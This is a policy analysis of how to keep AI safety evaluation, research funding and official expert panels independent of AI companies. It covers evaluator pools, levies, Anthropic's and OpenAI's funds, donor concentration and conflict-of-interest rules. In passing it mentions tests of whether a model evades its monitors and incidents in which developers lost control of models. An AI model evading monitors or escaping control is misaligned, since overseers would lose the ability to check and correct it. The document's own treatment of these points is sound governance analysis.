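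METR has gone further than the accountants in refusing money from the companies it evaluates, but Anthropic still selects its own evaluators, as the Gujarat plants selected their auditors. Money for a central pool would be the easiest part to arrange. It would be harder to create a body that companies do not control, with the authority to assign evaluators and require developers to admit them. Companies will object that each new team learns their secrets. They could reduce that risk by approving a list of evaluators in advance on security grounds, as long as they had no say in who was assigned from it.

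Staff are scarcer than money. A team of six at each of five developers would require 30 people, and a team of three to re-check each assessment would bring the total to 45, ten more than METR employed when Gyges was writing. Forty-five is equivalent to about 9 per cent of the 514 technical safety researchers who worked outside the frontier developers in the 2025 count. Recruiting that many is feasible, but most of those researchers do not evaluate models professionally, and many have funders or former employers that would disqualify them from some assignments. If only two qualified teams remain for a given subject, choosing between them by lottery gives little protection, because the company can befriend both.

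Re-checking is also harder than in Gujarat, where a technician could put another probe in the same chimney. AI models change within weeks, so developers would have to preserve the exact version the evaluators tested and the records they used. Even then, a second team could repeat a test of whether a model evades its monitors, but not a judgement that catastrophe is unlikely. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says repeatable tests matter alongside access.

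Developers could start with the re-checks while the pool of evaluators grows. Anthropic would keep METR, but an outside body would choose one or two assessments a year at random and send a team from another organisation to repeat them. That team would also read whatever Anthropic had redacted and report whether it supported METR's conclusions. METR would not know in advance which assessments the team would repeat, so it would have a reason to be careful with all of them.

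## Funding safety research at a distance from the companies

Developing the methods that evaluators rely on also costs money. The table compares the usual form of five funding arrangements for this research that limit the funder's power to steer the results.

| Arrangement | Who controls the money? | Can the payer withdraw it? | Who picks projects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public grants | A government and its agency | Yes, at the next budget | Agency staff, usually with expert reviewers |
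| Compulsory levy on companies | A body named in law | Only by changing the law | That body, or a panel it appoints |
| Pooled fund with an independent board | The board, once contributors have paid | Contributors can stop future payments | The board and its committees |
| Several rival philanthropies | Each donor | Yes, but rarely all at once | Each philanthropy's staff |
| Endowment given once and for all | Trustees | No | Trustees, or people they appoint |

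A sponsor that can stop paying can influence a fund's decisions without a veto. The board of a pooled fund may be free to choose this year's projects and still avoid one that would drive away its largest contributor next year. Even very large promises can lapse. Warren Buffett committed most of his giving to the Gates Foundation in 2006, later left it out of his estate plans, and in 2026 left it out of his mid-year gifts for the first time.

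A levy removes that threat. A charge of 0.5 per cent on revenue of $30 billion a year, roughly Anthropic's annualized revenue in the spring of 2026, would raise $150 million, about what Coefficient Giving spent on technical safety research in 2025. But researchers funded by a levy on revenue would have a reason to want the industry to grow. A fixed charge for each large model would weaken that incentive, though companies could then save money by training fewer, larger models.

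Public grants give researchers money that doesn't come from the companies, but the companies can still influence who gets the grants. In Holman and Bruner's model, public grants went to researchers whom industry money had made productive. To avoid this, an agency that funds alignment research could discount company-funded papers when it compares applicants' records.

An endowment gives researchers the most independence from the donor, provided the trustees sell any shares they hold in the donor's company. But nobody can take the money back if the trustees spend it badly, and trustees who appoint their own successors can keep one set of opinions in place for decades.

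### Two research bodies that industry paid for

The best-known success is the US Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. The government and vehicle makers fund it jointly, and the industry controls neither its board nor its committees. Vehicle makers would prefer findings that exhaust does little harm, while a regulator may welcome evidence that justifies its rules. Because both pay, each has a reason to object if the board favours the other, and neither can easily dismiss an unwelcome result by saying the other side paid for it.

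The institute's reputation rests largely on its reanalysis of Harvard's Six Cities study of air pollution. Parties who had distrusted the original study accepted the reanalysis. Reanalysis suits this kind of dispute because it lets outsiders check whether a result depends on the first team's choices, such as which other causes to allow for. It's also quicker than starting again. It can't reveal anything the first team failed to measure, so it works best when the dispute is about the analysis rather than the data.

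An AI version of the institute could do the same for a contested safety assessment, such as METR's partly redacted study of Anthropic's research. Both the company and its critics would have to agree on the institute before they knew what it would find, because one side will see a body set up after the dispute has started as the other side's idea.

Philip Morris International's money was received very differently. The company funded the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World, whose formal separation from the company did not win people's trust. Such separation limits what a company can do to the researchers it pays, but people can still question its motives for paying them. The public had good reason to question those motives after the tobacco industry's earlier research council, which had a board of respected scientists.

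It is hard to tell from two cases which feature mattered most. The Health Effects Institute had public funding to balance the private funding, but it also didn't have to overcome the tobacco industry's history, which might have discredited even a foundation with perfect rules. AI companies have a better record than cigarette makers, so formal separation may help them more, at least until one of them misuses it.

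### What Anthropic's fund leaves open

On 18 October 2026, Anthropic promised 5 per cent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Eight days later, the company's registration filing stated that it had already contributed the 846,840,960 shares, and did not mention a vote. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) reports this difference between the two documents, and discloses that the site is built with Anthropic's model Claude. At the price from the last private funding round, about $59 a share, the contribution was worth roughly $50 billion, about 90 times what the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025.

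Anthropic's "public benefit" fund is not yet separate from the company. Associated Press' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) describes it as an entity within Anthropic. The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, and Anthropic says it chose this form over a charity so that it could shift between different kinds of giving. According to the filing, until Anthropic's board approves a governance structure, it will decide who gets the money, and the shares may be donated to a third party or sold. A company can reverse a transfer to its own subsidiary much more easily than a completed gift to an outside charity.

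Anthropic promised to publish more about the fund's governance "in the coming months". It has also said that none of the fund's Anthropic shares will be used to pay for lobbying or political giving, though Token Runner points out that the filing does not repeat this. Adding this commitment to the fund's binding rules would be worthwhile, because a blog post is easy to replace.

The fund may have little to do with safety research. Anthropic says it keeps research on AI safety and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) within the company because that work has commercial as well as public value. It suggests the fund might make large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, perhaps workers whose jobs AI has disrupted. Outside safety groups could qualify as nonprofits, but the board will decide whether they get anything.

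The fund's growth formula creates a conflict of its own. The board may add shares worth up to another 2 per cent of the company each time the share price rises 50 per cent above the previous milestone, starting from the price at the public offering. The price must have closed above the new threshold on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, which rules out a brief spike. After three such rises the price would be about 3.4 times its starting level, and the fund could hold roughly 11 per cent of the company by Token Runner's arithmetic. Its value would then have grown by a factor of

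(11/5) × 1.5<sup>3</sup> ≈ 7.4.

A nonprofit that expected a steady fraction of the fund would therefore gain proportionally more from Anthropic's success than an ordinary shareholder. This arrangement is a poor way to pay people whose research might show that the company should slow down, though it is generous if the money goes to displaced workers.

Much depends on Anthropic's board, and a separate trust can appoint most of its members. In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who can refuse when commercial pressure conflicts with the company's mission, and recalls Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. The board there had the formal power to dismiss him and did so on 17 November 2023. Four days later, after an employee revolt and heavy pressure from investors, he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

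Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form for companies that pledge to balance shareholders' interests with the public good. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports experts' view that the company's arrangements leave it wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. One of the experts, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. By that standard, a grant to a group that wants frontier training halted would be much stronger evidence of the fund's independence than retraining grants would.

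Anthropic could fund safety research at a real distance with a fraction of these shares. Trustees who spend 4 per cent of an endowment each year would need about $13.9 billion to match the $554 million that the philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025. That is a little over a quarter of the fund at the last private price. Anthropic would have to give the shares outright to trustees it does not appoint, and the trustees would have to sell them and invest in something else. They would probably sell gradually to avoid pushing down the price, and they would become more independent as their holding shrank.

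### OpenAI's foundation, an industry pool and governments

The OpenAI Foundation has even more money tied to one company. In spring 2026 it owned 25.8 per cent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $220 billion at a valuation of $850 billion. An OpenAI co-founder runs its programme on resilience to AI, so a researcher who wants a grant to study OpenAI's failures must persuade someone with a long history at the company. The foundation could let an outside panel decide those grants and keep its own staff for subjects such as medicine, where OpenAI's interests are less directly at stake.

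The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the big AI developers, has an AI Safety Fund. Pooling contributions gives some protection to a researcher whose findings embarrass one company, since the others may welcome them. If developers were the only contributors, it would give almost none to a researcher whose findings threatened them all, for example by supporting a limit on the size of new models. In air pollution research, the remedy was to add a funder from outside the industry. How well any such fund protects researchers depends partly on what share of the money comes from developers, who appoints the people who choose projects, and whether a member can leave after a grant it dislikes.

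Governments already pay for a good deal of AI safety research, and sometimes share the cost, as Canada and Germany do for Bengio's LawZero. Shared funding is useful because German money could keep part of the work going if a new Canadian government lost interest or came to see the research as a threat to its AI industry.

### Would two Coefficient Givings be better than one?

A single dominant donor can narrow a field even though, unlike a company, it has no product to protect. Coefficient supplied so much of the field's money in 2025 that funding was as concentrated as if it had come from fewer than two equal-sized funders. Some donor advisers now argue that adding a second organisation of the same size would help the field more than doubling Coefficient's budget. At least one of them runs a donor advisory business and a small fund, and he acknowledges that he would benefit if there were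 more funders, but the argument can be judged without trusting him.

The concern about philanthropic funding rests mainly on how much grantees depend on one organisation. By one estimate from early 2025, many AI safety groups received about 80 per cent of their budgets from Good Ventures, usually through Coefficient. Such a group is likely to close if one programme officer changes their mind, while a group with five equal funders would lose a fifth of its income if one withdrew. Dependence can also affect decisions long before any money is at stake. People at nonprofits that Coefficient funds have been heard asking in strategy meetings what Coefficient would think of a plan.

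When a major funder stops supporting a topic, the field also does less work on it. By early 2025 Good Ventures had stopped supporting several kinds of work, among them many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital sentience, and organisations from the rationalist community around LessWrong, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each decision may have been sensible, but researchers in these areas had few other large funders to turn to. An outsider counting the field's publications a few years later could easily mistake the absence of such work for a lack of good ideas.

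Coefficient's own estimates support the case for other donors. It says the grants it recommends to them are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety, partly because Good Ventures is not well placed to fund them. As a private foundation, for instance, Good Ventures cannot pay for political campaigns and can do little for lobbying. However, a donor who simply follows Coefficient's recommendations adds another source of money but still leaves Coefficient to choose where it goes.

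Having more funders also raises the chance that one of them will make a bad grant. If each can act alone, a harmful project needs only one funder's support, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose, using invented rates, that each funder independently has a 10 per cent chance of mistakenly backing a particular harmful project and a 40 per cent chance of mistakenly rejecting a particular good one.

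| Number of funders | Chance that someone funds the harmful project | Chance that nobody funds the good one |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 19% | 16% |
| 3 | 27% | 6% |
| 5 | 41% | 1% |
| 15 | 79% | almost 0 |

Adding a second funder brings most of the benefit. It cuts the chance of losing the good project by 24 percentage points and raises the chance of funding the harmful one by 9. Going from five funders to 15 cuts the chance of losing the good project by only about 1 point and raises the chance of funding the harmful one by 38. If the harmful project would do far more damage than the good one would do good, even a second funder might not be worth adding.

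Funders can improve on these numbers by talking to one another. If five of them agree to back a risky project only when at least two approve, the chance of funding a harmful project falls to 8 per cent and the chance of missing a good one to 9 per cent, both lower than for a single funder. The rule makes most sense for work that could cause serious harm, such as experiments that make a model more dangerous in order to study it. Applying it to every project would bring back some of the conformity that having more funders is meant to reduce.

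Splitting Coefficient's existing staff into two organisations would achieve much less than it appears to in the table. Both halves would still depend on Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune, and would probably make similar mistakes because the same people trained their staff. The OpenAI Foundation has already hired its head of life sciences from Coefficient. A split would be more convincing if each half had its own endowment, or if the second organisation had a different donor and recruited from other fields, such as public health, aviation safety or foreign aid, where many experienced grant-makers have lost their jobs.

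By one count, only 30 to 60 people worldwide can judge AI safety proposals. In late 2025 Coefficient's technical safety team had three grant investigators for more than $140 million a year, or nearly $50 million each. A new foundation might hire these investigators away, leaving the field with two funders too busy to look at unfamiliar ideas. Coefficient's experience is mildly encouraging, though. As the team tripled in size, its grants grew almost in proportion, and by the team's own assessment the typical grant stayed about as good.

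### What distance costs

Researchers inside an AI company can study a model while it is still in training, with the records and computing power they need, and ask the engineers who built it what went wrong. An academic who relies on public grants may spend a year applying for money and then study a model the company has already replaced. Apollo's argument for working inside the companies applies to research as well as evaluation.

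Companies could support safety research with access instead of money. A developer could give a public agency a fixed amount of computing time and early access to its models, and let the agency decide which researchers use them. The company would still know who was working on its models and could obstruct their work, so the agency would need a written right to replace a researcher who lost access and to report why. This would be slower than arranging access through friends in Berkeley, but it would open the work to researchers without those connections.

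Public money also brings pressures, because governments have economic interests, as they did in tobacco. A government that counts on AI for growth or for its armed forces may prefer research on making models reliable enough to use over research on whether to build them. Ministers can cut a programme after an election or move it to a department with other priorities. A budget fixed for several years and an independent panel to choose projects both help, but a determined government can undo either.

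Distance from the companies matters more for some kinds of safety research than for others. Company money is tolerable for a method of catching deceptive models if rival laboratories can test the method, as it was for the ozone measurements that the chemical industry helped to fund. It is much more worrying for research on how likely a catastrophe is, or whether training should stop, because no one can quickly find out who was right. A government or foundation with limited independent money would do well to spend it on those questions first and let the companies pay for more of the engineering.

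## Setting up official expert panels on AI

A government that wants to know what existing research shows about AI risk usually convenes a panel. The organizers must decide who nominates the members, whom to exclude, and what to do about members who have a stake in the panel's conclusions. Three official bodies have handled these decisions differently.

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises research for governments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition, with Bengio as chair. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and must publish a summary of the evidence every year. The EU's scientific panel has 60 members, whose appointment the European Commission announced on 1 June (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

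Conflicts of interest matter most on the EU panel because it helps enforce a law, the AI Act. The panel can vote by majority to send a "qualified alert" about a model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that regulates AI. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and request changes.

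### Who nominates and who appoints

Governments have little control over who writes the Safety Report. Under the procedures for the first edition, set out in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair appoints the writers and has the final say on the wording. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate people to an advisory panel, but the panel gives only technical feedback. A lot therefore depends on the chair, and Britain chose Bengio, who is publicly alarmed about AI. But his contributors include people who disagree with him. Sayash Kapoor helped write the 2026 edition and Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser. Both are known for arguing that AI is a normal technology whose effects will take decades to spread.

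Governments make the final decision on who joins the UN panel. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General recommends 40 people after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. During the appointments in February 2026, Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

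The EU also held an open call, but the Commission had to appoint between one and three people from each EU country, if suitable candidates applied. Kai Zenner, who advises a conservative member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the most advanced AI. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025) wanted the Commission to look for the best people anywhere. The membership list on the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page includes at least one person from each of the 27 member states and 11 people from outside the European Economic Area.

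National quotas don't stop members from sharing an employer. Three of the EU panel's 60 members, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, work at the same centre at the University of Cambridge. They hold Irish, Italian and Spanish nationality, so they met the EU's rule, but the UN's limit would have excluded one of them. None of the three bodies limits how many members may depend on the same donor, though such a limit would matter more in this field.

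At least ten members of the EU panel also contributed to the Safety Report: Bengio, two of the writers, a senior adviser and six informal reviewers. An EU endorsement of the report would therefore not be fully independent.

### Whom the rules exclude

The EU has the strictest rule. The EU AI Act's *Article 68* requires panel members to be independent of every provider of AI systems. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* also bars them, throughout their term, from working for a provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence.

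This leaves several gaps. Someone who left a frontier developer the day before applying would be eligible. Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, is a member. The ban does not mention shares, although members must declare large holdings and the Commission can reject them on that basis. The ban also does not mention contracts held by a member's employer. Marius Hobbhahn, another member, runs Apollo Research, whose staff are assessing OpenAI's models inside the company.

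The same rule could exclude people it was not aimed at. Under the Act, a provider is any organization that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, even for free. If Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, released a system in Europe, he would probably have to leave LawZero or give up his seat.

The UN bars only its own employees from its AI panel. The panel includes people from the private sector, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The Safety Report's procedures don't exclude anyone because of their employer, but none of the 2026 edition's writers lists a frontier developer as an affiliation.

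### What exclusion costs: an invented pool of 40

Suppose a minister wants a panel of 12 and has a pool of 40 qualified people, ten in each of four specialisms (all numbers are invented). She removes current employees of frontier developers, then anyone who owns shares in one, then anyone who has received a grant from the field's dominant donor in the past five years.

| People left | Training frontier models | Testing models for danger | Cyber and biological security | Law, economics and society | Total |
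|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyone qualified | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Without current employees | 3 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 28 |
| Also without shareholders | 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 22 |
| Also without recent grantees | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 12 |

She still has 12 names, but none of them has trained a frontier model, and seven work on law, economics or society. She also needs all 12 to accept. If each independently has a 50 per cent chance of accepting, she can expect six members. At that rate, her chance of getting at least two people who test models is 94 per cent after the first cut, 81 per cent after the second and zero after the third.

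To avoid one donor's influence, the minister would have removed four of her five remaining testers. She would then have to trust the fifth completely, because nobody else on the panel could check its only specialist's claims. The Surgeon General's committee had the same problem with addiction, on which it had only one specialist.

She could instead let grantees fill up to four of the 12 seats, appointing the one remaining person who has trained a frontier model and three of the testers. The other eight seats would go to the tester without a grant, all four security specialists and three of the seven people from law and economics. The grantees could not win a vote on their own. But three of the four testers would share a donor, so the limit would protect the panel less on questions where the other members defer to the testers. The minister could partly fix this by asking a testing team from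 another country, with different funding, to check what the draft says on those questions.

If the field had several large donors, the last exclusion would rule out fewer people. More varied funders would therefore make it easier to appoint independent panels, as well as to pay for independent research.

### How the panels declare and judge conflicts

The EU asks for the most detail. The declaration form in the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) covers jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and research support from the past five years, including support for the applicant's institution. Applicants must list current investments of more than €10,000 in any company with an interest in the panel's work, and declare relevant interests of a spouse, child or parent. They decide for themselves whether to mention siblings and close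 friends, under a final question about anything else that might undermine independence. The Commission publishes the forms of everyone it appoints.

If an expert answers yes to a question, Commission officials decide whether the interest amounts to a conflict. If it does, they can refuse the appointment, keep the expert away from particular drafts, or make the expert abstain from a discussion or vote.

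An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel's members, which is 31 on a panel of 60. If 15 members had to abstain from a vote on OpenAI, the alert would still need 31 votes from the remaining 45, or 69 per cent of those taking part. Unless "members" means only those entitled to vote, each abstention makes it harder to issue an alert and so helps the company.

Candidates for the UN panel must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts when nominated, and keep the information up to date if appointed. But the resolution does not name anyone to judge these disclosures, set out what happens if there is a conflict, or require the disclosures to be published. It encourages companies and foundations to help pay for the panel's work. Those contributions must be public. This is sensible because members' own disclosures would not show whether an AI company was paying for the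 panel's travel.

The Safety Report's procedures call for transparency about contributors' interests. The 2026 edition's list of contributors gives their institutions but not their grants or shares. It shows that Bengio leads LawZero, for example, but not who funds LawZero.

### The climate panel's conflict rules

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate science for governments since 1988, and it adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011. The current version (IPCC, 2024) distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias. A person has a conflict if they could gain directly and materially from a report's conclusions. Bias is a strongly held point of view, which the IPCC addresses by choosing authors with different views.

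AI panels would benefit from copying this distinction. Mantas Mazeika, a member of the EU panel, works for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which led the November statement that called Anthropic unsafe. If the panel had to vote on an Anthropic model, the IPCC's approach would be to include people with other opinions too. That would not be enough if a member owned Anthropic shares, because a colleague with the opposite opinion does not cancel out a financial stake. The EU's form mixes the two by asking about both money and opinions that applicants have defended in public posts.

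The IPCC considers only current interests. An application for a particular job counts, but the possibility of applying for one later does not. In AI, this rule would miss many relevant interests because so many people move between nonprofits and companies. The EU's rule, which covers the previous five years, suits the field better, although it also doesn't cover future jobs.

The IPCC's elected scientific leaders judge most authors' conflict-of-interest declarations and can refer difficult cases to a committee that includes two members with legal expertise from UN bodies. An author can resolve a conflict by selling the investment that causes it or by staying out of the relevant decisions. In exceptional cases, the committee may keep an author whose conflict cannot be resolved, if the author's contribution is unique and the conflict will not harm the report. It must then publish the conflict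 and its reasons for keeping the author. The IPCC otherwise keeps the declarations confidential and eventually destroys them.

Confidentiality caused trouble when the IPCC chose an oil company employee to lead work on a chapter. Mathiesen (2025), in *Saudi Aramco employee named lead author of global climate report*, reported that the economist Mustafa Babiker had worked for Saudi Aramco for almost two decades. According to Mathiesen (2025), in *Saudis, US drive strife inside global climate science body*, critics had already denounced the proposal as "political capture". Babiker may well be a good economist and a fair author. But if the IPCC's leaders decided that he had no conflict, the policy did not require them to explain why, and outsiders cannot read his declaration. Publishing such declarations, as the EU does, would have given both sides more concrete information to argue about.

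### Should company experts vote or only give evidence?

Much of what a panel needs to know about frontier models is known only to the people who build them. Zenner argues that the best people in AI often have ties to industry, such as a grant or a contract to test models. He would accept this as long as enough members have no such ties and the panel is "impartial as a group". The science academies in the IAP, an international network, similarly observe that the most competent people in a field often hold posts that look like conflicts of interest. The academies prefer to judge each case separately.

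In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter to the European Commission, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues that AI companies have spent years cultivating academics and that officials cannot "actively manage" conflicts of interest in such a field. It quotes David Michaels's rule that a conflict must be eliminated, not managed. The ICCL expected the Commission to find enough good experts without ties. If the Commission could not, the ICCL said, experts with conflicts should sit on the Advisory Forum, a separate body where companies and civil society groups give their views.

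The council also argued that AI companies could challenge the panel's decisions in court if its members were not impartial, as a drug company had successfully done in a similar case in March 2024. This risk should worry even people who think members with ties can be fair, because a company facing an alert could look for a member who had consulted for its rival and try to have the whole decision overturned on that basis.

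Company scientists can share what they know without having a vote. Under the EU panel's rules, any three members can ask for a hearing with outside parties, and the Commission must publish the conclusions. But a hearing can't fully replace membership, because a member who reads every draft can point out mistakes that the others would not have noticed or known to ask a witness about. DuPont's scientist could do this as a member of the Ozone Trends Panel, which was large enough to limit his influence.

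How much a panel member's industry ties matter depends on what the panel does. The 14-person steering committee of *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), an international statement on AI safety research, included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, the AI developers' industry body. One such member can do little harm on a committee that summarises research, provided everyone knows where he works. On a panel that can trigger legal action against a company, current company staff should give evidence but not vote.

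### Who reviews the draft and how dissent appears

Companies influence the Safety Report as reviewers. Eighteen companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, reviewed the 2026 edition, along with about 30 civil society organisations. The writers decided which comments to accept. Some organisations, including SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, supplied both reviewers and writers. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, but the writers' colleagues are less likely than strangers to question assumptions they share with the writers.

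Under the IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013), experts review a first draft, and experts and governments review a second. The IPCC then publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies. The process that Bengio and colleagues describe does not include publishing this material. If it did, readers could see whether OpenAI had asked for a softer paragraph and whether the writers had agreed.

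The IPCC also lets governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line. Governments will find it hard to disown a summary they have approved, but they can also use the process to protect their interests. Oil-producing countries have sometimes opposed references to "fossil fuel", according to *Governmental Approval*. For the UN's AI panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed an advisory council that could change the wording by a two-thirds majority. The Assembly left this out of the panel's terms. The Assembly will hear from the panel's co-chairs up to twice a year but will not vote on the text. This keeps politicians out of the drafting but also makes it easier for them to ignore the report.

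The rules on dissent vary just as much. If the Safety Report's advisory panel cannot agree, the chair decides, and members who still disagree may put their views in a footnote or an appendix. The procedures offer this option to the countries' nominees but not to the writers. The IPCC (2024) requires review editors, who did not write the chapter, to make sure that an annex describes any significant scientific differences that remain. Neither the UN resolution nor the EU regulation contains a rule on publishing minority views, though the EU panel could add one to its own rules of procedure.

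The panel should publish the vote count and a page of reasons from each side with every alert, because officials need to know how divided its members were. An alert that passed by 31 votes to 29 would have the same legal effect as a unanimous one, but it should give a regulator less confidence. Publishing this information would take very little effort, and it would also show whether the members who voted against an alert were those with past ties to the company.

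### Government testing institutes

Britain and the United States also employ their own AI experts, who test models rather than summarising research. Britain's AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor whose investments included Anthropic. The government announced that he had agreed to steps to manage his conflicts of interest, including selling his personal holdings in companies that build such models. The institute's early senior staff included Jade Leung, from OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

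Few people outside the companies had their experience, so a government that refused to hire former company staff would have struggled to test anything. But nine of the institute's staff now also serve on the Safety Report's secretariat, alongside five from Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Bengio founded. The Safety Report must sometimes assess the government institute's own research, so it would be better for another part of government to provide the administrative support.

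The main American dispute began in December 2023, when Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about its plan to fund outside research as it set up an AI Safety Institute. They worried that NIST would choose recipients without open competition. They also wrote that findings in AI safety research were often "self-referential" and had not benefited from enough outside criticism. Press reports named RAND, which had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, as a likely recipient.

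The committee did not show that any award was improper. It asked for a competition with proper scientific review, which would have been right whether or not its suspicions were justified. An open competition would also have been better for RAND if it had the best proposal.

Another dispute concerned Paul Christiano, whom the government named the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024. Christiano had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI and then founded the nonprofit whose evaluation team became METR. He left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to take the government post. A month before he was named, the technology site VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. The report relied on anonymous sources, and no mass resignation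 followed.

Under the IPCC's distinction, Christiano's publicly stated high estimates of the chance that AI would end in catastrophe were a belief, not a financial interest. A government cannot ask an expert to have no opinion on his subject, but it can appoint other people who disagree. The department announced Christiano together with four other leaders, including Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher, though none of them shared responsibility for his technical judgements. His former role at Anthropic was a more ordinary conflict. American officials have to stay out of matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver, and for a year after leaving an employer they normally avoid specific cases involving it if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. Those rules deal reasonably well with shares and salaries, but less well with the friendships and shared donors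 that worried the House committee.

The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Civil servants who are independent of companies still depend on ministers, who can change an institute's name, priorities and leaders at any time. A panel has some protection against this if its members have fixed terms and other jobs.

### How to tell whether opposed parties trust a panel

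Praise for a panel before it has reached any conclusions is weak evidence of trust. Tobacco companies praised the Surgeon General for choosing his committee fairly, but the praise did them no harm at the time. People's reactions to a finding that hurts them are better evidence. A company that responds to an EU alert by disputing the test results is at least treating the panel as a scientific body, but if it attacks the members' employers and donors instead, the panel has a credibility problem even if the attack is unfair.

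Rivals' willingness to take part is another sign. The steering committee that Casper and Mindermann list includes four scientists from Chinese institutions, along with Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, two of the best-known Western campaigners on AI risk. The Safety Report's 2026 edition names China among the countries that nominated advisers, but not the United States, which attended the summit where the series began. The United States also voted against the UN panel's members in February 2026, although the Assembly had created the panel by consensus six months earlier. Neither body can claim the trust of the US government, even though US companies build most of the leading models.

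Before a panel publishes its findings, a minister could also test trust in it by asking an industry lobby such as Leading the Future and a campaign such as PauseAI which members they object to and what evidence would change their minds. If both object to the same few people, she can review those members' ties again. If one side objects to nearly everyone, changing the membership is unlikely to help.

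The EU panel may provide the first real test. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of their models, and on AI systems that improve themselves. If it issues an alert, the company concerned will have a strong reason to scrutinise the members' declarations of interest.
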